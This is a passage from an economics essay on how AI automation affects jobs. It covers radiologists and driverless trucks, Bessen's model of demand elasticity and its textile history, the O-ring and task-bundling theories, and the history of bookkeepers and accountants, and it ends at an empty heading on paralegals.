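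A radiologist could also lose work to a less qualified person with software. AuntMinnieEurope reported that Gleeson, a speaker at a European radiology congress in March 2026, warned about "other people using AI" to report chest X-rays with no national training body, exam or audit. A person would still sign every report, so a rule requiring a human reader would not prevent this unless it also required that reader to be a radiologist.

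### Why hospitals want more radiologists

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Total American employment grew faster, by 12.9 percent between 2014 and 2024. Pay and vacancies are clearer signs of the demand for radiologists. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa's figure of $520,000, probably from the previous year's survey, was already 48 percent above the 2015 average. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

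The supply of radiologists can't rise quickly to meet demand. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, but that was only 4 percent more than the year before, and those residents won't qualify until about 2030. Knowable Magazine reports a projection that the workforce will grow by 26 percent or more over the next three decades, which works out at less than 1 percent a year. The shortage of training places therefore explains the high pay and long vacancies, and has probably kept the number of radiologists below what hospitals would hire.

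Demand for scans has grown partly because Americans are getting older and more of them have had health insurance since the Affordable Care Act. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, much faster than the number of radiologists. The average radiologist must therefore be reading more, whether because of better software, longer hours or a different mix of scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez also says AI tools have added to demand by making imaging cheaper and faster, but gives no estimate of how much.

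Better evidence for that effect comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Across the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors ordered more scans once results came back in time to be useful, an example of what economists call elastic demand. Scanners also got faster in those years, so the switch to digital images doesn't explain all of the increase.

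Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software took over all of the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, hospitals would need about 1.56 times as many scans (1/(1 − 0.36)) to keep every radiologist busy. Growth of 60 percent in eight years would be just enough, but the recent growth of 25 percent in about seven years would not.

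The 36 percent figure is also too low for many radiologists. Some work remotely and do little except read scans. Before he started his company, Chang read 150 to 200 studies on each night shift in emergency radiology, which left a few minutes for each one and hardly any time for teaching. Radiologists like these would lose most of their work if software could read scans alone, even if their colleagues in teaching hospitals did not.

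### Hinton's reply

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together, and radiologists to become much more efficient.

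He is right that the technology does more image analysis each year. But his advice was about training people, and there he was wrong about the direction as well as the timing, because the number of radiologists, their pay and the number of training places all rose. Even if he meant only image analysis, hospitals still need to train radiologists if they have other work to do. His new forecast is also a different claim, not just the old one with a later date. More efficient radiologists could mean fewer radiologists, or the same number reading more scans, and he doesn't commit to either.

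Gans argues that radiologists were like canaries in a coal mine because their main task was so well suited to AI, and since they are thriving, we should be more confident that AI won't displace other workers. That would follow if hospitals had been free to replace radiologists with software and had chosen not to. But for most of the decade they weren't free to, and the software wasn't good enough. We can therefore infer little from this record about occupations that no licensing law or payment rule protects, such as software development.

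### Forecasts for truck drivers

Long-distance truck driving looked even easier to automate, since much of the job is following a known highway route. Frey and Osborne had estimated a 79 percent probability that heavy-truck driving could be automated. In December 2016 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter between 2.2 million and 3.1 million American jobs, including at least 80 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs, but it gave no date. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, published scenarios in which driverless trucks cut the demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030.

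BLS counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2012 and over 2.2 million in 2023, a rise of about 30 percent. Neither of these two later forecasts has failed yet, because one had no deadline and the other has until 2030. But even the low end of the transport forum's range would require the number of American drivers to fall by more than a million in about four years.

### Why the trucks were late

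*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists what happened to the companies that set out to build driverless trucks about ten years ago. Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down. Uber and Waymo gave up on trucks, TuSimple withdrew from the United States, and another company bought Embark after its share price collapsed. Kodiak left the highways to haul sand for oil drillers.

Highways were harder for automated trucks than engineers had expected. Engineers thought they would be easier than city streets, as they are for human drivers, but an automated truck's rare failures matter most, and those are very bad on a highway. A loaded truck moves fast and needs a long distance to stop, so its sensors have to detect trouble much earlier than a car's do. If it breaks down, it can block several lanes, and the law requires someone to put out warning devices behind it, which a truck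 with nobody in it can't do. Paxton reports that this requirement was a major obstacle for Aurora, the leading company.

Liability is also harder for trucks than for cars. Paxton points out that Tesla can sell driving software for cars fairly easily because a person sits at the wheel and takes responsibility for accidents. Without a driver in a truck, it is much less clear who is responsible. Private companies can insist on a human for the same reason. Trucking Dive reports that by late 2025 Aurora had five trucks regularly carrying customers' freight, but still kept an observer in the cab because the truck maker Paccar was worried about prototype parts and had asked for one. The software did the driving, but Aurora wasn't saving any labour because it still had to put a person in the truck.

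Government rules slowed driverless trucks less than they slowed imaging software, at least in Texas. The state has been more relaxed about driverless vehicles than California, and it began requiring operators to get authorization from its motor vehicle department only in 2026, according to Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*.

### Driverless freight in late 2026

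Aurora launched a second generation of trucks in August 2026, designed to run without the observer. Mogg reports that the company had passed half a million driverless miles by September. Kodiak has returned to the highway more cautiously, carrying freight between Dallas and Houston since April with an observer in the cab, whom it plans to remove by the end of the year. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that at the end of August the company judged its safety case, the evidence that the truck can run with nobody in it, to be 93 percent complete. On 1 December, Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) still described the company as nearing its driverless highway debut.

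| | Aurora | Kodiak |
|---|---|---|
| Start of driverless freight | April 2025, Dallas to Houston | December 2024, Texas oilfields |
| Driverless work so far | over 500,000 miles (September 2026) | over 40,000 hours (June 2026) |
| Trucks | aims for 200 by the end of 2026 | 35 (June 2026) |
| Highway service | ten routes across southern states | one route, observer still in the cab |
| Large customer agreement | 500 trucks, Hirschbach Motor Lines | 75 trucks, DTL Transport |

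*Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) gives the size of the DTL agreement, which dates from October 2026. These are real commercial services, but they are tiny compared with the occupation. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so all the miles Aurora's trucks had driven by September equal about five years of one person's work. If Aurora gets to 200 trucks, it and Kodiak will have about one driverless truck for every 9,000 heavy-truck drivers. Mogg's figure of 3.5 million American truck drivers would make the ratio smaller, but that figure must include people who drive lighter vehicles.

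Production could grow quickly. Paxton reports plans to build 1,000 of Aurora's new trucks in 2027. A driverless truck doesn't have to stop for sleep, but even if each one did the work of three people, those trucks would do the work of only 3,000 drivers, or 0.14 percent of the occupation. Carriers also say they struggle to hire, so the first trucks may go to routes that are hard to staff.

### Delay and offset

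The prediction that truck drivers would lose their jobs has failed so far only because driverless trucks have been delayed. They have carried too little freight to change its price, so cheaper freight can't have created the extra half million jobs. Software has also taken over too little of drivers' work to move them to other tasks. We therefore can't use the growth since 2012 to predict what will happen to drivers once the trucks work well. Long-haul drivers will then have less protection than radiologists, because driving takes up most of their day and Texas already allows trucks to run with nobody in them.

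Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because adoption has been delayed and partly because growth in scanning has offset some of the effect of automation. Software has been slow to take over reading because it handles only narrow tasks, is unreliable at new hospitals, and faces clearance, payment and insurance rules that all require a physician. Most of the growth in scanning seems to come from an older and better-insured population, which would have needed more radiologists with or without AI. Faster reading can itself lead to more scans, as it did when hospitals switched from film to digital images. But no hospital system has let software read most scans alone, so nobody knows yet whether the extra scans would then be enough to make up for the work radiologists lost.

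## Demand: when cheaper output keeps jobs

When automation lowers prices, jobs survive only if customers buy enough more to make up for the labour saved. James Bessen worked out how strongly customers must respond to lower prices, and tested the answer on American cotton, steel and car manufacturing, where automation first added jobs and later removed them.

### When higher productivity adds jobs

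Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts with a cloth industry whose only cost is labour. Each worker makes an amount *A* of cloth per hour, the industry uses *L* hours of labour, the hourly wage is *w* and the price of cloth is *p*.

1. Output is productivity times labour, or *A* × *L*.
2. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of the labour in each yard, so *p* = *w*/*A*.
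3. Customers buy a quantity *D*(*p*) that depends on the price, and firms make what they can sell. So *D*(*p*) = *A* × *L*, which gives *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*.

Productivity affects employment in two ways in the last equation. When *A* rises by 1 percent, each yard takes about 1 percent less labour, which reduces employment. But the price also falls by 1 percent, so customers buy more. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Employment therefore changes by (ε − 1) percent, so it grows if ε is above one and shrinks if ε is below one.

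Labour is the only cost, so all the money customers spend on cloth goes to workers. At a given wage, the industry employs more people only if total spending on cloth rises when the price falls.

If Bessen is right, faster automation isn't necessarily worse for workers, because the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, while the speed of automation determines how quickly. With an elasticity of 2, an industry that doubles its productivity in five years adds jobs faster than one that takes 20 years.

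### Why the elasticity falls

Bessen borrows his account of demand from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote in 1844 about the price of stone. When stone gets cheaper, existing buyers save money, and others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Customers value each use differently and buy stone for every use worth more to them than its price.

Suppose a customer has 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly from nothing to $10, and that weavers earn $10 an hour. (The figures are invented, but the method is Bessen's.)

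| Price per yard | Yards bought | Elasticity at that price | Yards woven per hour | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 16 |
| $5 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| $2 | 80 | 0.25 | 5 | 16 |
| $1 | 90 | 0.11 | 10 | 9 |

At $8, most possible uses of cloth are still too expensive, so a small price cut increases purchases by a large percentage. At $2, the customer already buys cloth for most uses, so a further cut adds little. Employment rises until the elasticity of demand falls to one, then declines, although productivity improves all the way down the table.

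Bessen proved that the elasticity also passes from above one to below one as the price falls when the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution, not only when they are spread evenly. But if an industry's price is already below the turning point when automation arrives, the industry loses jobs from the beginning instead of gaining them first.

The history of cloth fits this account fairly well. In the early 19th century, Bessen writes, the average American adult had one set of clothing, and families made much of their cloth at home. By the mid-20th century, most people had full closets and used textiles for curtains and upholstery, and further price cuts did little to increase sales.

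### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen fitted this model to consumption per person in the three industries and estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each series.

| | Early year | Elasticity | Late year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | 1995 | 0.02 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 1982 | 0.16 |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | 2007 | 0.15 |

By these estimates, a 1 percent rise in productivity would have added about 1.1 percent to cotton employment in 1810 and removed almost 1 percent in 1995. During the 19th century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. But the number of production workers in American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, while the number in the steel industry fell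 from over 500,000 to 100,000.

Economists have often explained this rise and fall by income. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as food and clothing. Bessen objects that this doesn't explain why Americans treated cotton cloth as a luxury in the 19th century and as a necessity in the 20th. He also thinks prices changed too much to ignore. Between 1810 and 2011, income per person rose 30-fold, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the price of cotton cloth fell by a factor of about a thousand.

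Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough". His model accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption, but consumption and productivity both rose for most of two centuries, and a flexible curve will fit two rising series closely whether or not one caused the other. Some of the growth in total demand also came from population growth rather than price. The US population was about 14 times larger in 1900 than in 1800, which Bessen allows for separately when he calculates employment. Imports took more jobs than his model predicts, in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

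The timing is better evidence for his account. Consumption of cotton cloth began to grow rapidly after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, as did consumption of steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856 and of cars after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. If rising incomes had been the main cause, the growth should have followed incomes more closely than inventions.

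### Factory weavers and hand-loom weavers

The power loom took over the hand-loom weaver's work of raising and lowering the lengthwise threads, sending the shuttle across, pressing the new thread into place and winding up the finished cloth. Weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and free stuck shuttles, and a beginner might keep a loom running only 20 percent of the time. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, calculates that an American weaver tending seven or eight power looms in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a weaver with one hand loom in 1802. He attributes much of the labour saving to what weavers learned on the job.

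That is a saving of about 96 percent, close to the 98 percent Bessen gives elsewhere, yet the number of factory weaving jobs still increased. Bessen (2015) adds that weavers' wages also rose sharply late in the century compared with those of other workers. But many of the new jobs probably replaced unpaid weaving on farms, so counting only factory jobs exaggerates how much weaving work automation created.

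In Britain, hand-loom weaving already employed many people, many of whom had work because spinning had been mechanized. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of labour around 1780 and 300 by about 1795. Weavers needed yarn, so when it became cheap, demand for weavers soared and many former spinners became weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the number of hand-loom weavers at 108,000 in 1788.

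| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay (old pence) | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers, including spinners | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay (old pence) | 121 | 124 |

British factories had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Hand-loom weavers' pay fell to 75 pence by 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that their weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

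Yet people didn't leave the trade. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a research summary, dates the fall in hand-loom weavers' numbers to the 1830s and notes that they outnumbered all cotton factory workers until 1833. Some weavers refused factory work because it meant long hours under discipline, and they were used to setting their own schedules at home. But most had no other work to go to. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry in Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived, was growing fast.

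The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the collapse in hand-loom weavers' pay, can't be the whole explanation before 1820. There were still 17 hand-loom weavers for every power loom then, and early power looms were hardly faster than hand looms. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept joining the trade while pay fell, which must have pushed it down further. The power loom is a much more convincing cause after 1820. By the mid-1820s it was about seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, and one boy with two power looms could do up to 15 times the work of a weaver at home.

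The British and American histories are compatible because growing demand for cloth in both countries protected the workers who made it most cheaply. Hand-loom weavers were competing with a close substitute that kept getting cheaper. An economist looking only at the cotton industry's sales, or only at the number of hand-loom weavers in 1820, would have wrongly concluded that the weavers' prospects were good.

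### When labour is only part of the cost

Many writers on AI use Bessen's threshold of one without his assumption that labour is the only cost. For example, Imas concludes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that an elasticity above one leads to more hiring. For most products, a threshold of one is too low, because firms also pay for materials, buildings and equipment, and saving labour does not reduce those costs.

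The elasticity needed for employment to grow is higher when labour is only part of the cost of a unit. The calculations that follow extend Bessen's model with invented figures, and don't come from his papers. Let *s* now stand for labour's share of the cost of a unit, rather than the fraction of labour removed, as it did in the earlier chair workshop example. If labour per unit falls by 1 percent, the cost falls by only *s* percent. If firms pass on the whole saving, sales rise by ε × *s* percent, and employment grows only if that is more than 1 percent, so the elasticity has to exceed 1/*s*. That threshold is 1 when labour is the whole cost, as in Bessen's model, 1.67 when labour is 60 percent of the cost, and 5 when it is 20 percent.

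The 1/*s* rule is exact only for small changes. For a large one, suppose a product costs $100, of which $60 is labour, and a machine halves the labour per unit. The price falls to $70, and sales have to double to keep everyone employed. If the elasticity ε stays the same as the price falls, sales grow by a factor of (100/70)^ε. Setting that equal to 2 gives ε = ln 2 / ln(100/70), or about 1.94.

Labour's share of the cost also shrinks as automation proceeds, because the other $40 stays the same. Each further halving of the labour per unit lowers the price by less, so demand must be more elastic to keep the same number of jobs.

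| | Labour cost | Price | Fall in price | Labour's share afterwards | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60 | $100 | | 60% | |
| First halving | $30 | $70 | 30% | 43% | 1.94 |
| Second halving | $15 | $55 | 21% | 27% | 2.87 |
| Third halving | $7.50 | $47.50 | 14% | 16% | 4.73 |

As an industry's price falls, demand must become more elastic for the industry to keep its jobs, but Bessen argues that demand grows less elastic as customers' wants are satisfied.

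The table also leaves out the cost of the machine. If the machine added $10 to the cost of each unit, the price after the first halving would be $80, and the break-even elasticity would rise from 1.94 to about 3.1. But new technology sometimes reduces other costs too. If it saved materials and equipment in the same proportion as labour, the break-even elasticity would fall to one. Something like this seems to have happened in cotton, where the price fell about as much as productivity rose. The cotton gin, which separates the fibre from the seed, helped American planters expand the supply of raw cotton enormously.

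For a single occupation, *s* is that occupation's share of the cost, which can be much smaller than the share of all labour. If radiologists' pay were a fifth of the cost of a scan, demand for scans would need a price elasticity above 5 for cheaper reading to keep them all busy through lower prices alone.

The simulated labour market in *Displacement Is Endogenous* also suggests that an elasticity slightly above one isn't enough. The runs with the most displacement had an elasticity of 1.5, which is already above Bessen's threshold, and displacement nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and 8. The simulation is a different kind of model, so it agrees with the 1/*s* rule only in general direction.

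### Competition, substitutes and full automation

If a firm keeps the savings from automation as profit, its customers have no reason to buy more. In the $100 example, if firms passed on only half of the saving, the price would fall by 15 percent and the break-even elasticity would be about 4.3 instead of 1.94. Competition usually forces firms to pass on more, and it can also increase demand for workers in other ways, as when American banks spent some of the savings from cash machines on opening more branches.

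Bessen notes that technology can attract customers by improving a product's quality, making it easier to customise or delivering it sooner, as well as by lowering its price. Doctors ordered more scans when digital images arrived faster, regardless of the price. This kind of demand can protect jobs even where an insurer pays most of the bill and patients hardly notice the price.

Bessen's model also requires that the product have no close substitute, or at least none whose price is changing much. Hand-loom weavers did not meet this condition, and some office workers may not either. A freelance illustrator who uses AI to work twice as fast can charge less, but a customer who is satisfied with a picture straight from an AI image generator may not hire an illustrator at any price. Demand for illustrators can therefore fall even when demand for pictures is very elastic.

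Finally, automation has to be partial, because extra sales create no jobs once machines do all the work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a less extreme version of this condition, using the example of an occupation that produces reports. If the tool and the worker each do something the other can't, then as the tool improves, the worker's part soon limits how many reports get finished, and selling more reports takes more workers. If the tool can easily do the worker's part, output can grow without more workers. Elastic demand therefore helps workers only while technology is a poor substitute for them.

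### Services that AI makes cheaper

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. Investors and lawyers have applied it to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Torsten Slok expects the same pattern for "cheaper legal services, consulting services and financial services", but objects that efficient engines created new uses for coal and cheaper advice might not do the same. Chang (2026) argues in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* that AI will expand legal work because lower costs will bring in clients and new kinds of legal work will appear.

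This is plausible for law, where prices are still high enough that many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer. Bessen reports that the number of paralegals rose while law firms were adopting software that searches documents for evidence, although that doesn't show that the software caused the rise. But labour corresponds to the coal in Jevons's example, and steam engines had no substitute for coal. If AI can do much of the additional legal work, people could use far more legal services without employing more lawyers.

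Estimates of the elasticity for such services are rare and weakly supported. The broadest recent set comes from OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). Richmond gave GPT-5.4 a description of each of more than 900 occupations and asked how much more of the occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. The estimates were among the highest for software developers and graphic designers and among the lowest for firefighters. They were 0.8 for home health aides and cleaners and 0.7 for childcare workers, on a plot whose scale ends at 1.8.

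On these figures, a few occupations have elasticities above Bessen's threshold of one, but hardly any exceed the 1.94 needed in the $100 example. Richmond combines the elasticities with estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI and how much its work needs a person, and concludes that AI could increase employment in occupations with 12 percent of US jobs. Another 18 percent of jobs are at higher risk of automation in the short term, and 24 percent are in occupations that may shrink but still need people for important tasks.

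The elasticities are guesses by a language model, GPT-5.4, and Richmond describes them as rough indicators. The model's figures for teachers were between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study using real data on Wisconsin teachers estimated 0.72. Richmond considers the estimates largely consistent with the economics literature, but if the model is as far out for other occupations, its numbers could easily place one on the wrong side of the threshold. Richmond also found almost no correlation between an occupation's elasticity and its exposure, so a high exposure score by itself gives little idea of whether demand will make up for the labour saved.

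*State of AI* (2026), a study of how customers use AI models through the service OpenRouter, found that demand for the models is fairly inelastic overall. This finding is about demand for AI, not for the work people produce with it. We can't infer from a law firm's willingness to pay for a better model how many more clients it would gain by lowering its fees.

The productivity gains from AI at work have so far been modest, so demand would not have to grow very much to keep employment constant. Most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15 to 30 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and sales would have to grow by the same percentage. If labour is 60 percent of the cost and firms pass on the whole saving, demand would need a price elasticity of a little over 1.7. That is lower than the elasticity needed if AI halved the labour required, but still higher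 than most of Richmond's estimates. The experiments also mostly measured people working with earlier and weaker models than those of late 2026.

Studies of earlier automation don't settle how often demand grows enough to keep jobs in an industry. Bessen lists research in which information technology raised employment in many industries and lowered it in others. One study found that firms that adopted robots hired more people, two found that robots had no effect on total employment, and another found that robots reduced it. A firm that automates can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so adopters can hire more people while the industry as a whole loses jobs. Bessen expects the automation of the next decade or two to move many workers between industries, even if it doesn't reduce the total number of jobs.

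## Task reallocation: what workers do after part of the job is automated

When a machine takes over one task of a job, it frees some of the worker's time. A lawyer who no longer has to read boxes of documents could take on more cases or prepare each case better. Taking on more cases keeps every lawyer employed only if there is enough demand from clients. Preparing each case better can keep them employed without new clients, as long as existing clients will pay for the extra care.

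### The last tasks matter most

Suppose machines take over a share *a* of the time needed to produce each unit of output, and the remaining tasks take as long as before. A worker can then produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much in the same working day. The last column of the table also includes time for checking the machine's work, set at an invented 5 percent of the original time.

| Share of time automated | Time left per unit, out of 100 minutes | Output per worker | Output per worker with 5 minutes of checking |
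|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 10 times | 6.7 times |
| 99% | 1 minute | 100 times | 16.7 times |

Automating the first half of a job doubles output per worker. Going from 98 to 99 percent doubles it again, because it halves the time people still spend on each unit. If each unit also needs five minutes of checking, that makes little difference at first, but once nearly all the work is automated, the checking can take far longer than the work left to people. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole process can go.

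In May 2026 Dario Amodei used the same arithmetic to describe a better future than he had warned of earlier. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that remaining work expands to fill the day and makes people ten times as productive. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, he qualified this almost at once, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

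Amodei's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that everyone keeps their job. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers who lose 90 percent of their tasks to AI might have less legal work to do, so firms would need fewer lawyers. The arithmetic also depends on people being able to do the remaining tasks all day. For example, a manager who used to make one difficult decision a day would have to make ten.

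### When the quality of each task affects the rest

Freed time can be worth more than the 1/(1 − *a*) rule suggests. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks.

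In a simple example, a worker has two tasks and an eight-hour day, and the quality of each task equals the number of hours spent on it. The numbers are invented, but the method is theirs. Output is the product of the two qualities, so four hours on each task gives 4 × 4 = 16. Then a machine takes over one task, and the worker spends all eight hours on the other.

| Quality of the machine's work | Output |
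|---|---|
| 4 (as good as the worker was) | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| 3 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 |

When a machine takes over one of a worker's two tasks, it can do that task half as well as the worker did without lowering output, because the worker then does the other task much better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise pay, and that exposure scores overstate displacement because they add up tasks as if they were independent.

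The multiplying formula probably exaggerates the benefit. In a job with ten equal tasks, a machine that did one of them as well as the worker would free a tenth of the day. The simple rule puts output at 1.1 times its old level, while the multiplying formula puts it at 2.6 times, which is hard to believe for most office jobs. A lawyer who has already read a contract carefully gains little from reading it for another hour. The formula is more convincing for work that depends heavily on attention, such as a negotiation or a difficult diagnosis.

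A firm also has more reason to automate a task when the worker has few others left. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay the worker afterwards. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores. A reader who commented on the essay was gloomier about jobs with many tasks, arguing that workers might become more valuable with each task they lose, until a firm automates the last one and they are suddenly out of work.

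### When a task can leave the job

Gans and Goldfarb assume that the worker keeps the remaining tasks, but a firm could automate one task and give the rest to someone else. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that whether it does depends on the cost of separating the tasks. When separation is cheap (a weak bundle), AI takes over a task, the job gets narrower, and employment can fall if lower prices don't raise demand much. When separation is expensive (a strong bundle), AI helps with the task but the worker still provides the whole service.

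In *The task is not the job*, a Silicon Continent essay that draws on *Messy Jobs*, his 2026 book with Li and Wu, Garicano explains why separating a job's tasks is expensive. One reason is that firms often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug can reveal a much harder problem with the customer's account. Wu spent time at a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that splitting routine work from delicate work would mean constantly switching between AI and people, which would cost too much.

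Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at another. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Keeping tasks together also makes it clearer who is responsible. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, it is hard to tell who caused the mistake, so banks, regulators and clients want someone they can hold responsible for the whole document.

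Some of these costs may fall. If AI gets better at recognising delicate calls, the Hangzhou company will need fewer switches. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers, because it could leave only "shells of jobs" that many more people could do for less pay.

The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several in a row. If AI can do four consecutive steps, a person is needed only at the beginning and the end, but if those steps alternate with human ones, a person has to take the work back each time. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI could therefore change by very different amounts.

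Most of this is theory. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), direct evidence on how AI is regrouping tasks in real projects is limited, and Garicano acknowledged in his talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Without an independent measure of the cost of separating tasks, researchers may also call a bundle strong just because the occupation has survived.

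### Losing the easy tasks or the expert ones

Even if a worker keeps all the remaining tasks, pay depends on how many other people could do them. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers, but accounting clerks' pay rose and inventory clerks' pay fell. To explain the difference, Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. The hardest remaining task then determines who can enter. Automating the easy tasks therefore raises pay and leaves fewer people qualified, while automating the hardest task lowers pay and leaves more people qualified.

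To test this, Autor and Thompson counted a task as more expert if its official description used rare, specialised words, so they did not have to judge for themselves which tasks were difficult. They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a standard measure of how much occupations differ, its wages rose by 18 percent. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from wages. Apart from the effect of expertise, employment tended to grow in occupations that gained tasks and shrink in those that lost them.

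Autor and Thompson's result for pay is easier to accept than their explanation for employment. They acknowledge in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk became more productive and employers didn't need much more bookkeeping. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming a price elasticity of demand above one. If limited demand was the reason, the shortage of qualified people explains less of the fall.

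*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They found that only automation that lowers the expertise required predicts stagnant wages and job losses, whereas Autor and Thompson would expect that kind of automation to add jobs. Klein Teeselink and Carey warn that 39 countries is a small sample. New workers may also take years to enter an occupation after it becomes easier, so both findings could be right over different periods.

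### Bookkeepers and accountants

Electronic spreadsheets went on sale in 1979. They could instantly do calculations that took bookkeepers and accountants many hours, so it would have been reasonable to expect both occupations to shrink.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Accountants and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Number employed in the US | 1.62 million in 1980, 1.11 million in 2018 | 1.6 million in the mid-2020s |
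| Pay | $13.07 an hour in 1980, $18.17 in 2018, after inflation | median of $81,680 a year |
| BLS projection to 2034 | down 6 percent | up 5 percent |

The clerks' figures for 1980 and 2018 come from Autor and Thompson, and the other figures come from Silicon Continent. Garicano considers the clerks' work a weak bundle because software can record transactions and reconcile ledgers without doing the rest of the job. An accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs audits that banks and regulators rely on, and can be held legally responsible for those audits.

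Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation in 2013, and the occupation shows no sign of collapse yet. The comparison is still weaker evidence for accountants than for clerks, because most of the optimism about accountants rests on a BLS projection, which assumes that technology will keep changing at its past pace. Spreadsheets can't have caused all of the clerks' decline, since employers also bought payroll and accounting software over those 38 years.

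Handel notes in a BLS study that software may replace accountants who mainly prepare tax filings and leave other accountants unaffected. Those other accountants do a wider range of work, and filling in tax forms is only one of their tasks. BLS counts tax preparers separately, and their number fell from 95,800 in 2008 to 86,600 in 2018, although BLS had projected a 3 percent rise.

Task reallocation helped the clerks who kept their jobs, but half a million clerk jobs still disappeared, and the clerks who lost them needed further training to become accountants.

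### Paralegals

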